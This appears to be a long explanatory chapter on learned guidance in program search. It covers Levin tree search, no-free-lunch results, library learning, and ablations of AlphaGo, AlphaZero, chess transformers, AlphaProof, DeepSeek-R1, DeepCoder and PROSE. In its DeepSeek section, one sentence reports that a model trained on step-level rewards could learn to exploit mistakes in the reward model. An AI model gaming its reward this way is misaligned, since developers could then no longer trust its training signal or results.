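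Counting candidates doesn't prove that every search must be slow, since a clever algorithm might avoid checking most of them. Levin gives a reason for caution in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, the text of a 2021 talk. The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov once asked a seminar whether multiplying two numbers has to take time proportional to the square of their length, and Anatoly Karatsuba soon found a faster way. No one has proved that search problems in general need exponential time. Complexity theorists have shown that finding a short program to fit given examples is, in some formal versions, at least as hard as any search problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. But those results describe the worst case, and they apply to trained guides as much as hand-written ones.

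Levin also doubts that the constant has to be enormous. Every wasted bit in a searcher's encoding of programs doubles the search time, so a good searcher needs a compact language. He suspects that people have one, because brains that evolved for jumping in trees can prove Fermat's theorem, though he calls this "just a feeling". If he is right, the guide that people use comes partly from evolution and works on problems they did not evolve to solve.

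Ray Solomonoff, another founder of the theory, observed that a solver can use past problems to write useful programs more briefly, for instance by reusing parts of old solutions, which lowers 2ᴸ. In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) recount this observation and show that training on a dataset can at best double the search speed for each bit of information the dataset shares with the solution. A dataset that shares ten bits with the solution can therefore make the search up to about a thousand times faster.

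### Searching in the guide's order

Random sampling can draw the same wrong program many times, but Levin tree search avoids this. *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues, 2018) adapts the method from Levin's idea. The possible programs form a tree, in which the root is the empty program and every branch adds one operation. The guide, called a policy, gives each branch a probability, and the probability π of a partial program is the product of the branch probabilities along its path. The search always extends the partial program with the lowest *d*/π, where *d* is its depth.

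A search that always extends the most probable partial program can fail. Suppose the guide gives probability ½ to a first operation that leads into an endless chain with only one possible continuation at each step. Every program in that chain has probability ½, so the search follows it forever and never reaches a solution of probability ¼ elsewhere. Ranking programs by depth divided by probability, lowest first, prevents this because the ratio rises with each step along the chain, so the search eventually turns to other programs.

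If the solution has depth *d* and probability π, the search extends at most

1 + *d*/π

partial programs before it gets there. The proof is short. Call the solution's cost *c* = *d*/π. Everything that the search extends before the solution costs no more than *c*, so each tip of the tree explored so far has a depth of at most *c* times its probability. The probabilities of the tips add up to at most 1, so their depths add up to at most *c*. Apart from the root, every partial program lies on the path to some tip, so there can't be more than *c* of them.

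With ten steps and a probability of 0.9 at each, the limit is about 30 extensions, and with 0.5 it is about 10,000. Sampling needs nearly the same numbers on average (at 0.9, about three programs of ten steps each, or 30 operations), but only the tree search guarantees them. Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2023), in *Levin Tree Search with Context Models*, add that no algorithm can do much better in general, because for any policy there are sets of problems on which every search needs a number of extensions proportional to *d*/π in the worst case. Sampling is still faster when correct programs are plentiful. If half of all the programs at some depth work, a few random draws will find one, while the tree search first tries everything shallower.

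The result applies to any tree and any policy. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) applies it to trees where each branch is a step in a language model's reasoning. Orseau and his co-authors wrote in 2018 that a person could write the policy by hand, and their 2023 paper trains a policy directly to make *d*/π small for the solutions it has seen. The 2023 policy combines simple learned statistics about small patterns on the board and doesn't use a neural network. On a sliding-tile puzzle with 24 tiles, it solved every test case, while a neural network with the same training set solved less than 1%.

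### When the guide is wrong

The 2018 experiments of Orseau and colleagues show how a few bad predictions can account for most of the positions a search extends. They ran the search on 1,000 levels of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. With a uniform policy and a limit of 100,000 extensions per level, it solved 88 levels. With a trained neural network as the policy, it solved all 1,000, as did a planning program with hand-written heuristics. The network-guided search extended 2.7 million positions on 998 levels and 3.9 million on the other two. In training, the network learned only from the levels it could solve in a single attempt, about 65% of the total, and it was a poor guide to the hardest.

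Mixing the guide with a uniform policy limits the damage a bad guide can do. The simplest way is to split the search equally between them, which takes at most twice as long as using whichever policy would have done better alone. This guarantee is useful for short programs, but useless for ten-step programs built from 100 operations, because twice the time of blind search is 6 million years.

Mixing at each step works much better when the guide is only occasionally wrong. If the guide usually gives the right operation a probability of 0.9, and 1% of the probability at each step goes to a uniform choice among the 100 operations, an operation that the guide had ruled out has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. Sampling a ten-step program with one such operation takes about 28,000 tries, well under a second at a million tries a second. With two such operations it takes about four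 minutes, and with three it takes 26 days. In Sokoban, adding 1% of noise this way slightly increased the search needed for easy levels but cut the total from 6.6 million extensions to 5 million.

This partly answers the worry that a search can never find what its guide has excluded, since a guide need not exclude anything. Search time depends on how often the correct program departs from what the guide expects. According to Chaudhuri, language models trained on large amounts of code guide a search well when programs follow familiar patterns, but producing programs with an entirely new structure remains a hard open problem. In this calculation, a program with a new structure has many steps the guide did not expect, and with four such steps out of ten the search would already take 600 years.

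Signs of partial progress can also shorten a search. Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2024), in *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, give the example of a tree with two branches at every point and one solution at depth 100, where a blind search may have to visit 2¹⁰⁰ leaves. If 1,000 points halfway down are marked and the solution lies below one of them, a search that first finds the marked points and then explores below each needs about 1,000 × 2⁵¹ visits, over 500 billion times fewer. Their algorithm restarts the search from promising points and divides the search time among them. In the best case, *q* restarts along the way reduce a search time of *T* to a multiple of *q* times the *q*-th root of *T*.

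With a reliable sign after step five, finding a ten-step program would take 10¹⁰ + 10¹⁰ tests, or less than six hours, instead of 10²⁰ tests. The toy puzzle has such a sign, because *crop* gives a grid of the right size. But a sign can mislead, because other operations in a larger DSL might also produce the right size. The 2024 paper proves that for a family of search trees with such signs, no search can avoid the extra work that misleading signs cause. The paper's weights for restart points could be learned or set by a person.

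### Shrinking the space without training

When several programs do the same thing, a search needs to keep only one of them. In the toy DSL, *mirror*, *flip* and *turn* can produce at most eight different results, since a grid has only eight orientations. There are 59,049 ways to write ten of these operations in a row, but a search that merges equivalent programs as it goes keeps at most eight of them. Orseau and his colleagues describe an extreme case in which the tree doubles at every level, but merging leaves only 2*d* positions at depth *d*, even with a uniform policy.

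Most synthesis systems can't prove that two programs are equivalent, so they merge programs that give the same results on the examples. This is riskier, because a search given only the first pair of the toy puzzle might keep *turn* and discard *mirror*.

Deduction can also narrow the choice at a particular step. In the toy puzzle, the output of pair 1 is not two identical halves side by side, so no correct program can end in *double*, which rules out 36 of the 216 programs. Chaudhuri explains that in some systems deduction also splits the specification into smaller goals. If the last step is *recolour*, the earlier steps only have to produce the right shape, in any colour.

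Types prevent meaningless steps, such as mirroring a number, by specifying what kind of value each operation takes and returns. If only 20 of the 100 operations accept the kind of value that the previous step produced, there are 20¹⁰ ten-step programs, and testing them all takes about four months instead of 3 million years.

All these methods change the arithmetic as a guide does. Types that leave 20 options have the same effect as a guide with *p* = 1/20, and deduction that leaves two has the same effect as one with *p* = ½. But the number of options left depends on the problem, and it may stay close to *b* when the specification is loose.

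### Shorter programs from a library

Merging, deduction and types all reduce the number of options at each step, whereas a library reduces the number of steps. Suppose the shortest solution to a task in the 100-operation DSL has 12 steps, made up of four three-step routines that also appeared in earlier solutions. If the system has stored 20 such routines as single operations, including these four, the DSL has 120 operations and the solution has four steps. There are then 120⁴ candidates, about 207 million, and testing them takes three and a half minutes. Without the library, testing all 10²⁴ candidates would take 32 billion years.

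A library enlarges the vocabulary, but a rich DSL can gain many operations before that outweighs the benefit of shorter solutions. If a library divides the length of solutions by *f*, it reduces the search until the number of operations reaches *b* to the power *f*, which in this example is 100³, or a million. In the toy DSL, where the stored routine only cut three steps to two, the limit was 14 operations.

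Library learning finds these routines automatically by looking for code that several programs share. In one of Chaudhuri's examples, one program replaces every full stop in a text with a hyphen, and another replaces every hyphen with a comma. Both are instances of "replace every α with β", which goes into the library as a function with two arguments. DreamCoder, which also trains a network to guide its search, finds such patterns by rewriting programs according to fixed rules. Stitch, a later system, uses its own search to find them several orders of magnitude faster. Neither way of finding patterns needs a neural network, so a system can learn a library from data without gradient descent.

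A system can learn a library of routines from solved tasks, but it must already be able to solve some, and the library speeds up later tasks only if they use the same routines. A person can also write the library in advance, as anyone who designs a DSL does to some extent.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

The strongest general results on the need for information are the no-free-lunch theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready from the 1990s. They compare algorithms that search a finite space for good points, learn about a point only by testing it, and never test the same point twice. Averaged over all possible assignments of values to points, these algorithms all perform equally well. For example, if a prize is hidden at random in one of *N* boxes, a searcher must open (*N* + 1)/2 boxes on average to find it, whatever order it chooses.

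A search can therefore do better than chance only if some problems are more likely than others and its order suits them, or if it learns something other than the results of its tests. Program search meets both conditions. If all problems were equally likely, the world would have almost no regularity. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to assign yes or no to every string of ten bits, but fewer than 2¹⁰¹ programs of up to 100 bits, so nearly all of these assignments have no short program. Trying short programs first therefore assumes that real tasks are unusual. The search can also read the examples instead of only testing programs against them, as it could to work out that the toy solution must contain *crop*.

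The information a search needs can be measured in bits. Cutting 10²⁰ candidates to a million takes about 47 bits. The types in the earlier example supply 23 of them, and the library supplied about 52 bits for its 12-step program. The number of bits needed is the same whether they come from a programmer, deduction, evolution or training on millions of solved tasks.

Mathematics supports the claim that program search needs a guide when the shortest correct program is more than a few steps long, if "guide" includes anything that makes the right program easier to reach. It doesn't support the claim that the guide must be learned. Achille and Soatto's theorem on shared information puts a limit on what training can contribute, but hand-written knowledge with the same content would save as much time.

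There is still a practical case for learning. Achille and Soatto also prove that the number of doublings from training can't exceed the length of the shortest description of the process that generates the data. If a few pages could describe all the regularities in a set of tasks, a person could in principle write them, but as the description gets very long, training has more to offer and writing it by hand becomes impractical. This is awkward for Chollet, because the fewer "atoms of meaning" the world has, the more realistic it is to list them by hand. His case for learning is stronger if there are very many atoms, or if the rules for combining them are hard to put into words.

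Whether a guide must be combined with explicit search depends on how good the guide is. A guide that chooses each step correctly with probability 0.99 writes a ten-step program correctly about nine times out of ten without search. For a 1,000-step program, it needs about 23,000 tries on average, and a verifier to identify the correct one. A better guide can partly substitute for a larger search, and vice versa, but search becomes harder to do without as programs get longer.

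None of these results rules out a larger network becoming a more accurate guide. Achille and Soatto calculate how much additional training data can help, using a conjecture about human-written text called Hilberg's law. With unlimited data, the number of times training doubles the search speed approaches *T*ᵝ, where *T* is the length of the reasoning that solves the task and β is a constant between 0 and 1. Each doubling is one bit of help. If β were ½, a solution a hundred times as long would get only ten times as many bits from training. But if every step involves a fresh choice, that solution needs a hundred times as many. On that model, pretraining on more data would make the search much faster, but search time would still grow exponentially with the solution's length. The conjecture concerns text, though, so this limit may not apply to reinforcement learning, which produces new data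 by trial and error.

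## What AlphaGo and AlphaZero show, and how far the analogy holds

Chollet illustrates guided search with two examples from board games, the chess player and AlphaGo. In October 2024, Knoop and Chollet reported that ARC contestants were making progress with techniques similar to AlphaProof's, a theorem prover inspired by AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero. Game programs give unusually clear evidence about learned guidance because researchers can remove the network or the search from a program and measure the drop in playing strength on a single scale.

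### Go before deep networks

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 × 19 points, each trying to surround more territory than the other. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, gives about 250 legal moves per turn and about 150 turns per game, compared with 35 and 80 for chess. That makes roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible games of Go and 10¹²³ of chess, so no computer can play through them all.

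Chess programs look a limited number of moves ahead and score the positions they reach with a formula. Even a formula that only counts the pieces on each side works well. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov with this kind of search in 1997, but the same approach failed in Go for decades. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, a survey from 2012, explains that a player with less territory often has a better strategic position to make up for it. The best scoring formulas judged Go positions at the level of a beginner.

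Monte Carlo tree search, which transformed computer Go from 2006, does without a formula. It estimates how good a position is by finishing the game many times with random or nearly random moves and counting the wins. The program keeps a tree of positions and repeats four steps until its time runs out:

1. It descends from the current position, choosing the most promising move at each point, until it reaches the edge of the tree.
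2. It finishes the game from there with quick random moves, which is called a roll-out.
3. It adds the result to the win and visit counts of every position on the path.
4. It adds the first new position of the roll-out to the tree.

A good move can lose its first few random games, so the program must not stop trying it too early. A common version of the search, called UCT, adds a bonus to each move's win rate that shrinks as the program tries the move more often. With a large enough bonus and enough time, UCT is certain to find the best move, though this may take a very long time.

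Silver and colleagues rated several Go programs on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. GnuGo, which used older search methods, scored 431. Pachi and Crazy Stone, which used Monte Carlo tree search, scored 1,298 and 1,929. The European champion, Fan Hui, was rated 2,908. The strongest of these programs already narrowed their search with simple statistical models of expert moves, so Go programs used learned guidance before they used deep networks.

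### How two networks steer the search

AlphaGo added two deep networks to Monte Carlo tree search. The policy network gives each legal move in a position a probability, so the search considers fewer moves at each point. It learned from about 30 million positions in games between strong amateurs, and it predicted the human player's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. The value network estimates who will win from a given position, which reduces the need to play every line to the end. It learned from 30 million positions, each taken from a different game that AlphaGo's networks had played against themselves.

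During the descent, AlphaGo chooses the move with the highest

*Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N*ₜₒₜₐₗ / (1 + *N*).

*Q* is the average result of the simulations that have gone through the move, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. *P* is the policy network's probability for the move, *N* is the number of visits to the move, and *N*ₜₒₜₐₗ is the total number of visits to all moves in the position. The constant *c*, which was 5 in AlphaGo, controls how much the search explores.

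Suppose a position has had 100 visits, so that *c* × √*N*ₜₒₜₐₗ is 50. The numbers below are invented.

| Move | Probability *P* | Visits *N* | Average result *Q* | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 49 | 0.24 | 50 × 0.40 / 50 = 0.40 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.40 | 39 | 0.15 | 50 × 0.40 / 40 = 0.50 | **0.65** |
| C | 0.13 | 12 | −0.10 | 50 × 0.13 / 13 = 0.50 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 50 × 0.001 / 1 = 0.05 | 0.05 |

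Move A has the better average, but the search picks B because it has tried B less often. It follows B to the edge of the tree, where the policy network supplies probabilities for the next moves. AlphaGo evaluates the new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one roll-out. If this evaluation is −0.25, B's average falls to 0.14 and its total to 0.63, so the next simulation goes to A. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, because visit counts are less sensitive to a few lucky results than averages are.

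The search will eventually try a move that the network underrates, such as D, because the move's bonus grows with the square root of the total number of visits. But a move with a tenth of the probability needs a hundred times as many simulations to reach the same bonus. At *P* = 0.01 an untried move reaches a bonus of 0.5 after 100 simulations, and at *P* = 0.001 after 10,000.

### Taking the parts out

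Silver and colleagues removed parts of AlphaGo and played the resulting versions against each other. In versions without the policy network, they used a small pattern model trained on human games instead.

| Version of AlphaGo on one machine | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Complete program | 2,890 |
| Search without the value network | 2,416 |
| Search without roll-outs | 2,177 |
| Search without the policy network | 2,077 |
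| Search without either network | 1,457 |
| Policy network without search | 1,517 |

AlphaGo's search and its policy network each have an Elo rating of about 1,500 without the other, lower than the Go program Crazy Stone. The complete AlphaGo is rated almost 1,400 points higher than either. If the Elo scale holds over so large a gap, the policy network alone would beat the complete program about once in 2,700 games.

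The experiments also show that a network that plays better on its own doesn't necessarily guide search better. The researchers improved the policy network, which had been trained to predict human moves, by letting it play against itself. The new version beat the old one in more than 80% of games when neither used search, but AlphaGo played better with the old version. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because humans consider a range of promising moves, while the improved network concentrated on a single best one.

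Speed also matters. The policy network was more accurate when it evaluated each position in all eight orientations and averaged the outputs. Without search, the most accurate version won 69% of its games against the standard network, but it took over 11 times as long per position and won only 5% with search.

In 2017 Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described AlphaGo Zero, which learned from no human games at all. It has one network with two outputs, a vector **p** of move probabilities and an estimate *v* of the result. It starts with random weights and plays against itself, running a search of 1,600 simulations for every move. The search produces its own move probabilities **π** from the visit counts, and these are usually better than the network's. When the game ends with result *z*, training adjusts the weights to reduce

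(*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p**,

plus a small term that keeps the weights from growing. The first part pulls the network's estimate towards the actual result, and the second pulls its move probabilities towards those that the search found. The improved network then makes the next search stronger. In this design the search is the network's teacher as well as its partner during play.

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, reached 5,185 Elo with search and 3,055 without it. In a single pass, the network alone was nearly as strong as the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, which was rated 3,144 and ran its search on 176 graphics processors. Search still added over 2,000 points to the new network. That gain was larger than in 2016, whereas it should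 have shrunk if better guidance made search unnecessary, although the two programs differ in too many ways for a direct comparison.

### Chess, where hand-written guidance worked

AlphaZero used almost the same method for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. Its best-known result is a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, then a leading program. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, and Stockfish about 60 million. AlphaZero also won when it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, and so examined about one ten-thousandth as many positions.

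This does not mean that AlphaZero used less computation, because evaluating one position with a large network takes far more than applying Stockfish's formula, and the two programs ran on different hardware. Producing AlphaZero's training games also took 5,000 specialised chips about nine hours. An earlier paper, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), gives speeds of 80,000 positions per second for AlphaZero and 70 million for Stockfish. It also reports that extra time per move improved AlphaZero's strength more than Stockfish's, so additional search helped more with the better guide.

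Stockfish's search was guided too. Strong players and programmers had given it features for judging a position, such as pawn structure and king safety, and many rules for skipping unpromising moves. Alpha-beta pruning also let it discard lines that provably could not change its choice. Its match with AlphaZero therefore compared learned with unlearned guidance, and chess programs with unlearned guidance had been stronger than the best humans for years. In Go, nobody had managed to write good enough guidance by hand. Both games support the claim that a large search needs guidance, but only Go supports the claim that the guidance has to be learned.

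Chess engines have since moved towards learning. According to Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Stockfish 16 evaluates positions with a small network designed for speed. The network learned from the position scores of an older Stockfish that used human heuristics, so hand-written heuristics helped to train the network that replaced them. Both Stockfish 16 and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that builds on AlphaZero, still search, but Leela uses a much larger network and examines fewer positions.

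### Exchanging search for training

A developer can use computing power to train a better network or to search longer during play. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this tradeoff in Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and let them play with search trees of different sizes. On the 9 × 9 board, ten times as much training made up for about 15 times less search at the same playing strength, until the tree had only one node, which means no search.

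Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training. He suggests that the amounts are so close because a search only has to solve the position in front of it, while training has to prepare the network for every position it might meet. By that reasoning, training is the better use of compute when a system will face the same kind of problem millions of times, and search is better when each problem is different, as Chollet designed ARC's problems to be.

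The experiment also gives a reason to be cautious about relying on training alone, because each extra row and column on the board multiplied the training needed for perfect play by seven. Going from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 thus takes over 100,000 times as much computation, though the 9 × 9 board needed only about three hours on one graphics card. The rates come from small boards on which perfect play is possible, and every network had trained with a search of 64 nodes. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) studies a similar trade-off in language models, where developers can draw many answers to each question instead of one. It finds that when they do, the best choice can be to train a model on more data than the usual formulas recommend for its size.

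Ruoss and colleagues tested how well chess networks can play without search. They collected positions from 10 million online games and had Stockfish 16 score every legal move in each, which would take a single copy of the program about 24 years. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the scores. It scores each legal move once and plays the one with the best score. In the table below, the networks that evaluate positions look one move ahead, and "400 simulations" means a Monte Carlo tree search with that many simulations.

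| Chess player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy output only | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value output only | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy output only | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value output only | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Transformer with 270 million parameters | 2,299 | 95.4% |
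| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | 2,935 | 100.0% |

Leela's network is strong enough to play almost as well without search as AlphaZero does with 400 simulations. Yet 400 simulations add 440 points to Leela's value output, nearly as many as the 478 they add to AlphaZero's.

The transformer also reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people, a level that Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster. Ratings from different pools of players are hard to compare, though, and against other programs it was rated 2,299. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) also describes BT4, a network from the Leela project, as grandmaster-level. Without search, BT4 won all five games against a person rated a little over 2,100, who is a strong club player rather than a grandmaster.

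Puzzle scores overstate how well the networks play. *Stop Regressing* (2024) changed how such a transformer learns from Stockfish's scores, and the transformer then matched AlphaZero with 400 simulations on puzzles. But as the table shows, players with equal puzzle scores can be 170 points apart in full games. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) trained a Leela network on puzzles alone, and it became better at puzzles but about 260 points weaker as a player.

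These networks owe much of their strength to search, because they learned by imitating programs that search. Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve a Leela network further through self-play without search. After about two thousand training steps, it solved 94.9% of puzzles, up from 93.9%, and its playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly. The newly solved puzzles were near misses, where the original network had ranked the winning move second or third. It learned no solution to which the original network had given a probability below about 5%. Self-play without search can only teach the network moves that it already plays often enough to win with.

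Chess therefore gives some support to both sides on whether learned guidance must be combined with explicit search. Scaling up training can bring a searchless network close to the level of an older program that searches. But search improved every network that Ruoss and colleagues tested with and without it, and it also produced the data used to train the searchless networks.

### Where program search differs from a game

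The size of the search space is a secondary difference between Go and program search. In the earlier example, a DSL of 100 operations gives 10²⁰ ten-step programs, far fewer than the 10³⁶⁰ games of Go. But an ordinary programming language, with arguments, loops and no fixed program length, allows unlimited programs.

Go, however, tolerates more mistakes than program search does. A player can make many second-best moves and still win, and the search starts again from the actual position after each reply. A program usually fails if a single step is wrong. Unfinished attempts are also harder to judge in program search. In Go, random play wins noticeably more often from a good position than from a bad one, and ten thousand roll-outs are enough to detect a difference of two percentage points. If only one ten-step program solves a puzzle, finishing at random after the right first step succeeds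 once in 10¹⁸ tries. Finishing at random after a wrong first step never succeeds, but no realistic number of roll-outs would reveal the difference.

A program search can instead measure how close its output is to the target, but such measures can mislead. In the toy puzzle from the first section, the right first step is *crop*, which turns pair 1 into a grid of the correct size with every cell the wrong colour. Adding *recolour* makes two of the four cells right, while adding *mirror* instead makes only one right, although the solution needs both. A value network could learn to score these steps correctly, but only if its training tasks resemble the new one.

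Program search has one advantage over games, because a computer can check in a fraction of a second whether a program reproduces the examples. A chess engine can rarely prove that a move wins, because the end of the game is too far off. Program search can therefore work with a guide that is wrong most of the time. But a wrong program can also pass the examples, as the toy puzzle showed, whereas the rules of Go determine who has won.

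The analogy is weakest when it comes to practice. AlphaZero could play as many games against itself as its computing power allowed, always facing an opponent of its own level in the same game it would be tested on. A program searcher can also generate endless practice tasks by writing random programs and running them on random inputs, but these tasks may not resemble the ones that people will set. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each of AlphaZero's three games, and none of those networks had to play a game with unfamiliar rules, whereas every ARC task has its own rule. AlphaZero shows that a learned guide can handle positions it has never seen, which is a weaker kind of novelty than Chollet has in mind.

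### From games to proofs

AlphaProof applied AlphaZero's approach to a domain much closer to program search. It works in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. Google DeepMind (2024) describes it as a pretrained language model coupled with AlphaZero's reinforcement learning algorithm. Together with the geometry system AlphaGeometry 2, it scored 28 of 42 points on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. That is a silver-medal score, one point short of gold, which 58 of the 609 contestants won.

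Proofs have no opponent, so AlphaProof needed a substitute for self-play. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, trained it on millions of problems that software had translated into Lean. For each of the hardest problems, the system also generates millions of variants and trains on them before trying again. This form of test-time training gives a system one way to practice for a task unlike anything in its training data, by generating new data from the task itself.

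Lean also gives AlphaProof two things that AlphaZero had. After each step, it returns exactly what remains to be proved, so the search has a well-defined position to evaluate. The theorem statement is a complete specification, so any proof that passes Lean's check is correct. ARC's examples are incomplete specifications, and a search modeled on AlphaProof would still need a way to choose among the programs that fit them.

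### Why tree search failed for DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to apply AlphaZero's method to ordinary written reasoning while developing R1, a model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a paper on how research ideas develop, lists DeepSeek's reasons for abandoning Monte Carlo tree search early in the project. There are exponentially more possible texts than chess games. The researchers limited the number of continuations at each point to keep the tree manageable, but this could leave the model stuck on mediocre solutions. They also found it hard to train a value model that could judge unfinished answers, and without one R1 couldn't improve itself through search as AlphaZero had.

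A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and typically chooses each one from a vocabulary of around 100,000. That allows about 10¹²⁸⁰ possible passages of 256 tokens, a few short paragraphs, compared with about 10³⁶⁰ games of Go. But most of those passages are nonsense that the model would almost never write, so size alone can't explain the failure. The value model was probably the harder problem. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) points out that a model writing a long answer often goes back and corrects itself, so the beginning of the answer is a poor guide to whether the end will be right. Moves in Go can't be withdrawn this way, because a stone stays on the board unless the opponent captures it.

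DeepSeek also abandoned a related idea, rewarding the model for each good intermediate step. In general reasoning, it was hard to define a step or tell whether one was correct, and the model being trained could learn to exploit mistakes in the model that gave the rewards. DeepSeek succeeded by letting the model write complete answers and rewarding only the final result. For a mathematics problem, the reward is 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, while DeepSeek-V3, the earlier model in the same family, solved 39.2%. Easy checking therefore carried over from games to reasoning, but the search tree and the value network did not.

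This was one company's experience with early versions of one model, and others have kept trying. *DeepSearch* (2025) uses Monte Carlo tree search in the reinforcement learning of a language model, with each move in the tree being a passage of 256 tokens. Solutions are limited to 16,384 tokens, so the tree is at most about 64 moves deep, less than half the length of a game of Go. In tests with passages of 128 to 1,024 tokens, longer passages left the tree with fewer branches and made it less likely to contain a correct solution.

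When a solver builds a program step by step from a DSL, it can run the unfinished program and look at the grid produced so far. That grid serves as a position, like a board or a list of remaining proof goals. A 256-token passage of free-form reasoning can end in the middle of an argument, so it is not a position in this sense. AlphaZero's method should therefore transfer more easily to program search in a DSL than to free-form reasoning, if someone can train a network to judge the intermediate grids.

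## Experiments that switch learned guidance on and off

Silver and colleagues measured what AlphaGo's networks contributed by removing them and letting the rest of the program play. Researchers in program search run the same kind of experiment, called an ablation. They compare searches with and without a trained guide, keeping the DSL, the verifier and the time limit fixed.

The result depends on what replaces the guide, since a search with good hand-written rules is harder to beat than one that tries operations in arbitrary order. It also depends on the time limit, because a guide that makes a search 50 times faster may let it solve many more tasks in a minute but hardly any more in an hour.

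### DeepCoder and the value of one more step

DeepCoder writes short programs that process lists of whole numbers. One program in its DSL keeps the negative numbers in a list, multiplies them by four, sorts them and reverses the order. The output contains clues about the program, because its numbers are all negative multiples of four in descending order. A neural network reads five input-output examples and estimates, for each of the DSL's 34 functions, the probability that the program uses it. An ordinary search then builds the program, trying the most probable functions first.

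Balog, Gaunt and colleagues (2016), in *DeepCoder*, tested the network on 500 three-step programs, each of which behaved differently from every training program on at least one input. The baseline search had no network and used the overall frequency of each function in the training programs, so it too had learned a little from data. The table shows how much time per task each search needed to solve a given share of the tasks.

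| Search method | Guide | 20% of tasks | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first search | Frequencies | 41 ms | 126 ms | 314 ms |
| | Network | 2.7 ms | 33 ms | 110 ms |
| Likely functions first, adding others after each failure | Frequencies | 80 ms | 335 ms | 861 ms |
| | Network | 1.3 ms | 6.1 ms | 27 ms |
| λ², which combines enumeration with deduction | Frequencies | 18.9 s | 49.6 s | 84.2 s |
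| | Network | 0.23 s | 0.52 s | 13.5 s |

The network made the searches between 3 and 95 times faster. But the DSL has only about 2 million three-step programs, and the depth-first search tests about 3 million a second, so it could try them all in under a second without guidance. The network therefore saved time on these tasks but did not make any more of them solvable.

Balog and his co-authors therefore also tried five-step programs, of which there are about 10 billion, using a network trained on four-step programs. The network still made the searches much faster. Without it, the second method twice ran past the limit of 10,000 seconds. Some of what the network had learned therefore carried over to longer programs, though they used the same functions. Each extra step multiplies the number of programs in this DSL by roughly 100, so a sixtyfold speed-up is not quite enough to search programs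 one step longer in the same time.

Balog and colleagues also trained a network to write whole programs by itself. It needed 292 seconds per task to solve 20% of the three-step tasks, while depth-first search guided by the other network needed 2.7 milliseconds. The network dates from 2016, and they did not rule out that a better one would match the search's speed.

### A guide for a search that already had good rules

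PROSE, a Microsoft system that has shipped in Excel, uses deduction to learn text edits from examples. If a program has to turn "Yann" into "Y.L" and its last operation joins two pieces of text, the first piece must be "Y" or "Y.", so PROSE can search for each piece separately. Every program it finds fits the examples, but as many as 10²⁰ programs can fit one to three examples. PROSE therefore uses a scoring formula that favours programs likely to work on new inputs.

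Vijayakumar, Batra and colleagues (2018), in *Neural-Guided Deductive Search for Real-Time Program Synthesis from Examples*, trained a network to predict the best score that each branch of this search could reach, so the search could skip poor branches. The network learned from about 400,000 decisions PROSE had made while solving real customers' tasks. On 73 new tasks, with one example each, the guided search found the intended program for 50 and plain PROSE for 49. The guided search explored half as many branches and was 1.67 times as fast on tasks that took PROSE at least half a second.

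Even this modest gain is uncertain. The researchers reported the version that did best on the test tasks, but on separate validation tasks it solved 64%, compared with 70% for PROSE alone. Another version solved 53 of the 73 test tasks but was slower than PROSE. A more accurate network was so slow that its running time cancelled out any time it saved, as had happened with AlphaGo's most accurate policy network.

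In the same experiment, Vijayakumar and colleagues also gave PROSE a badly matched guide, a DeepCoder network trained on randomly generated programs. With one example per task, this network made the search even faster, but it cut off branches containing correct programs in 65% of the tasks. Their own network, trained on customers' tasks, also made such mistakes. In one task, the program only had to copy the first number from a list of coordinates. Because the output contained punctuation, the network favored programs that join several pieces of text, and it led the search to a program that failed on other inputs.

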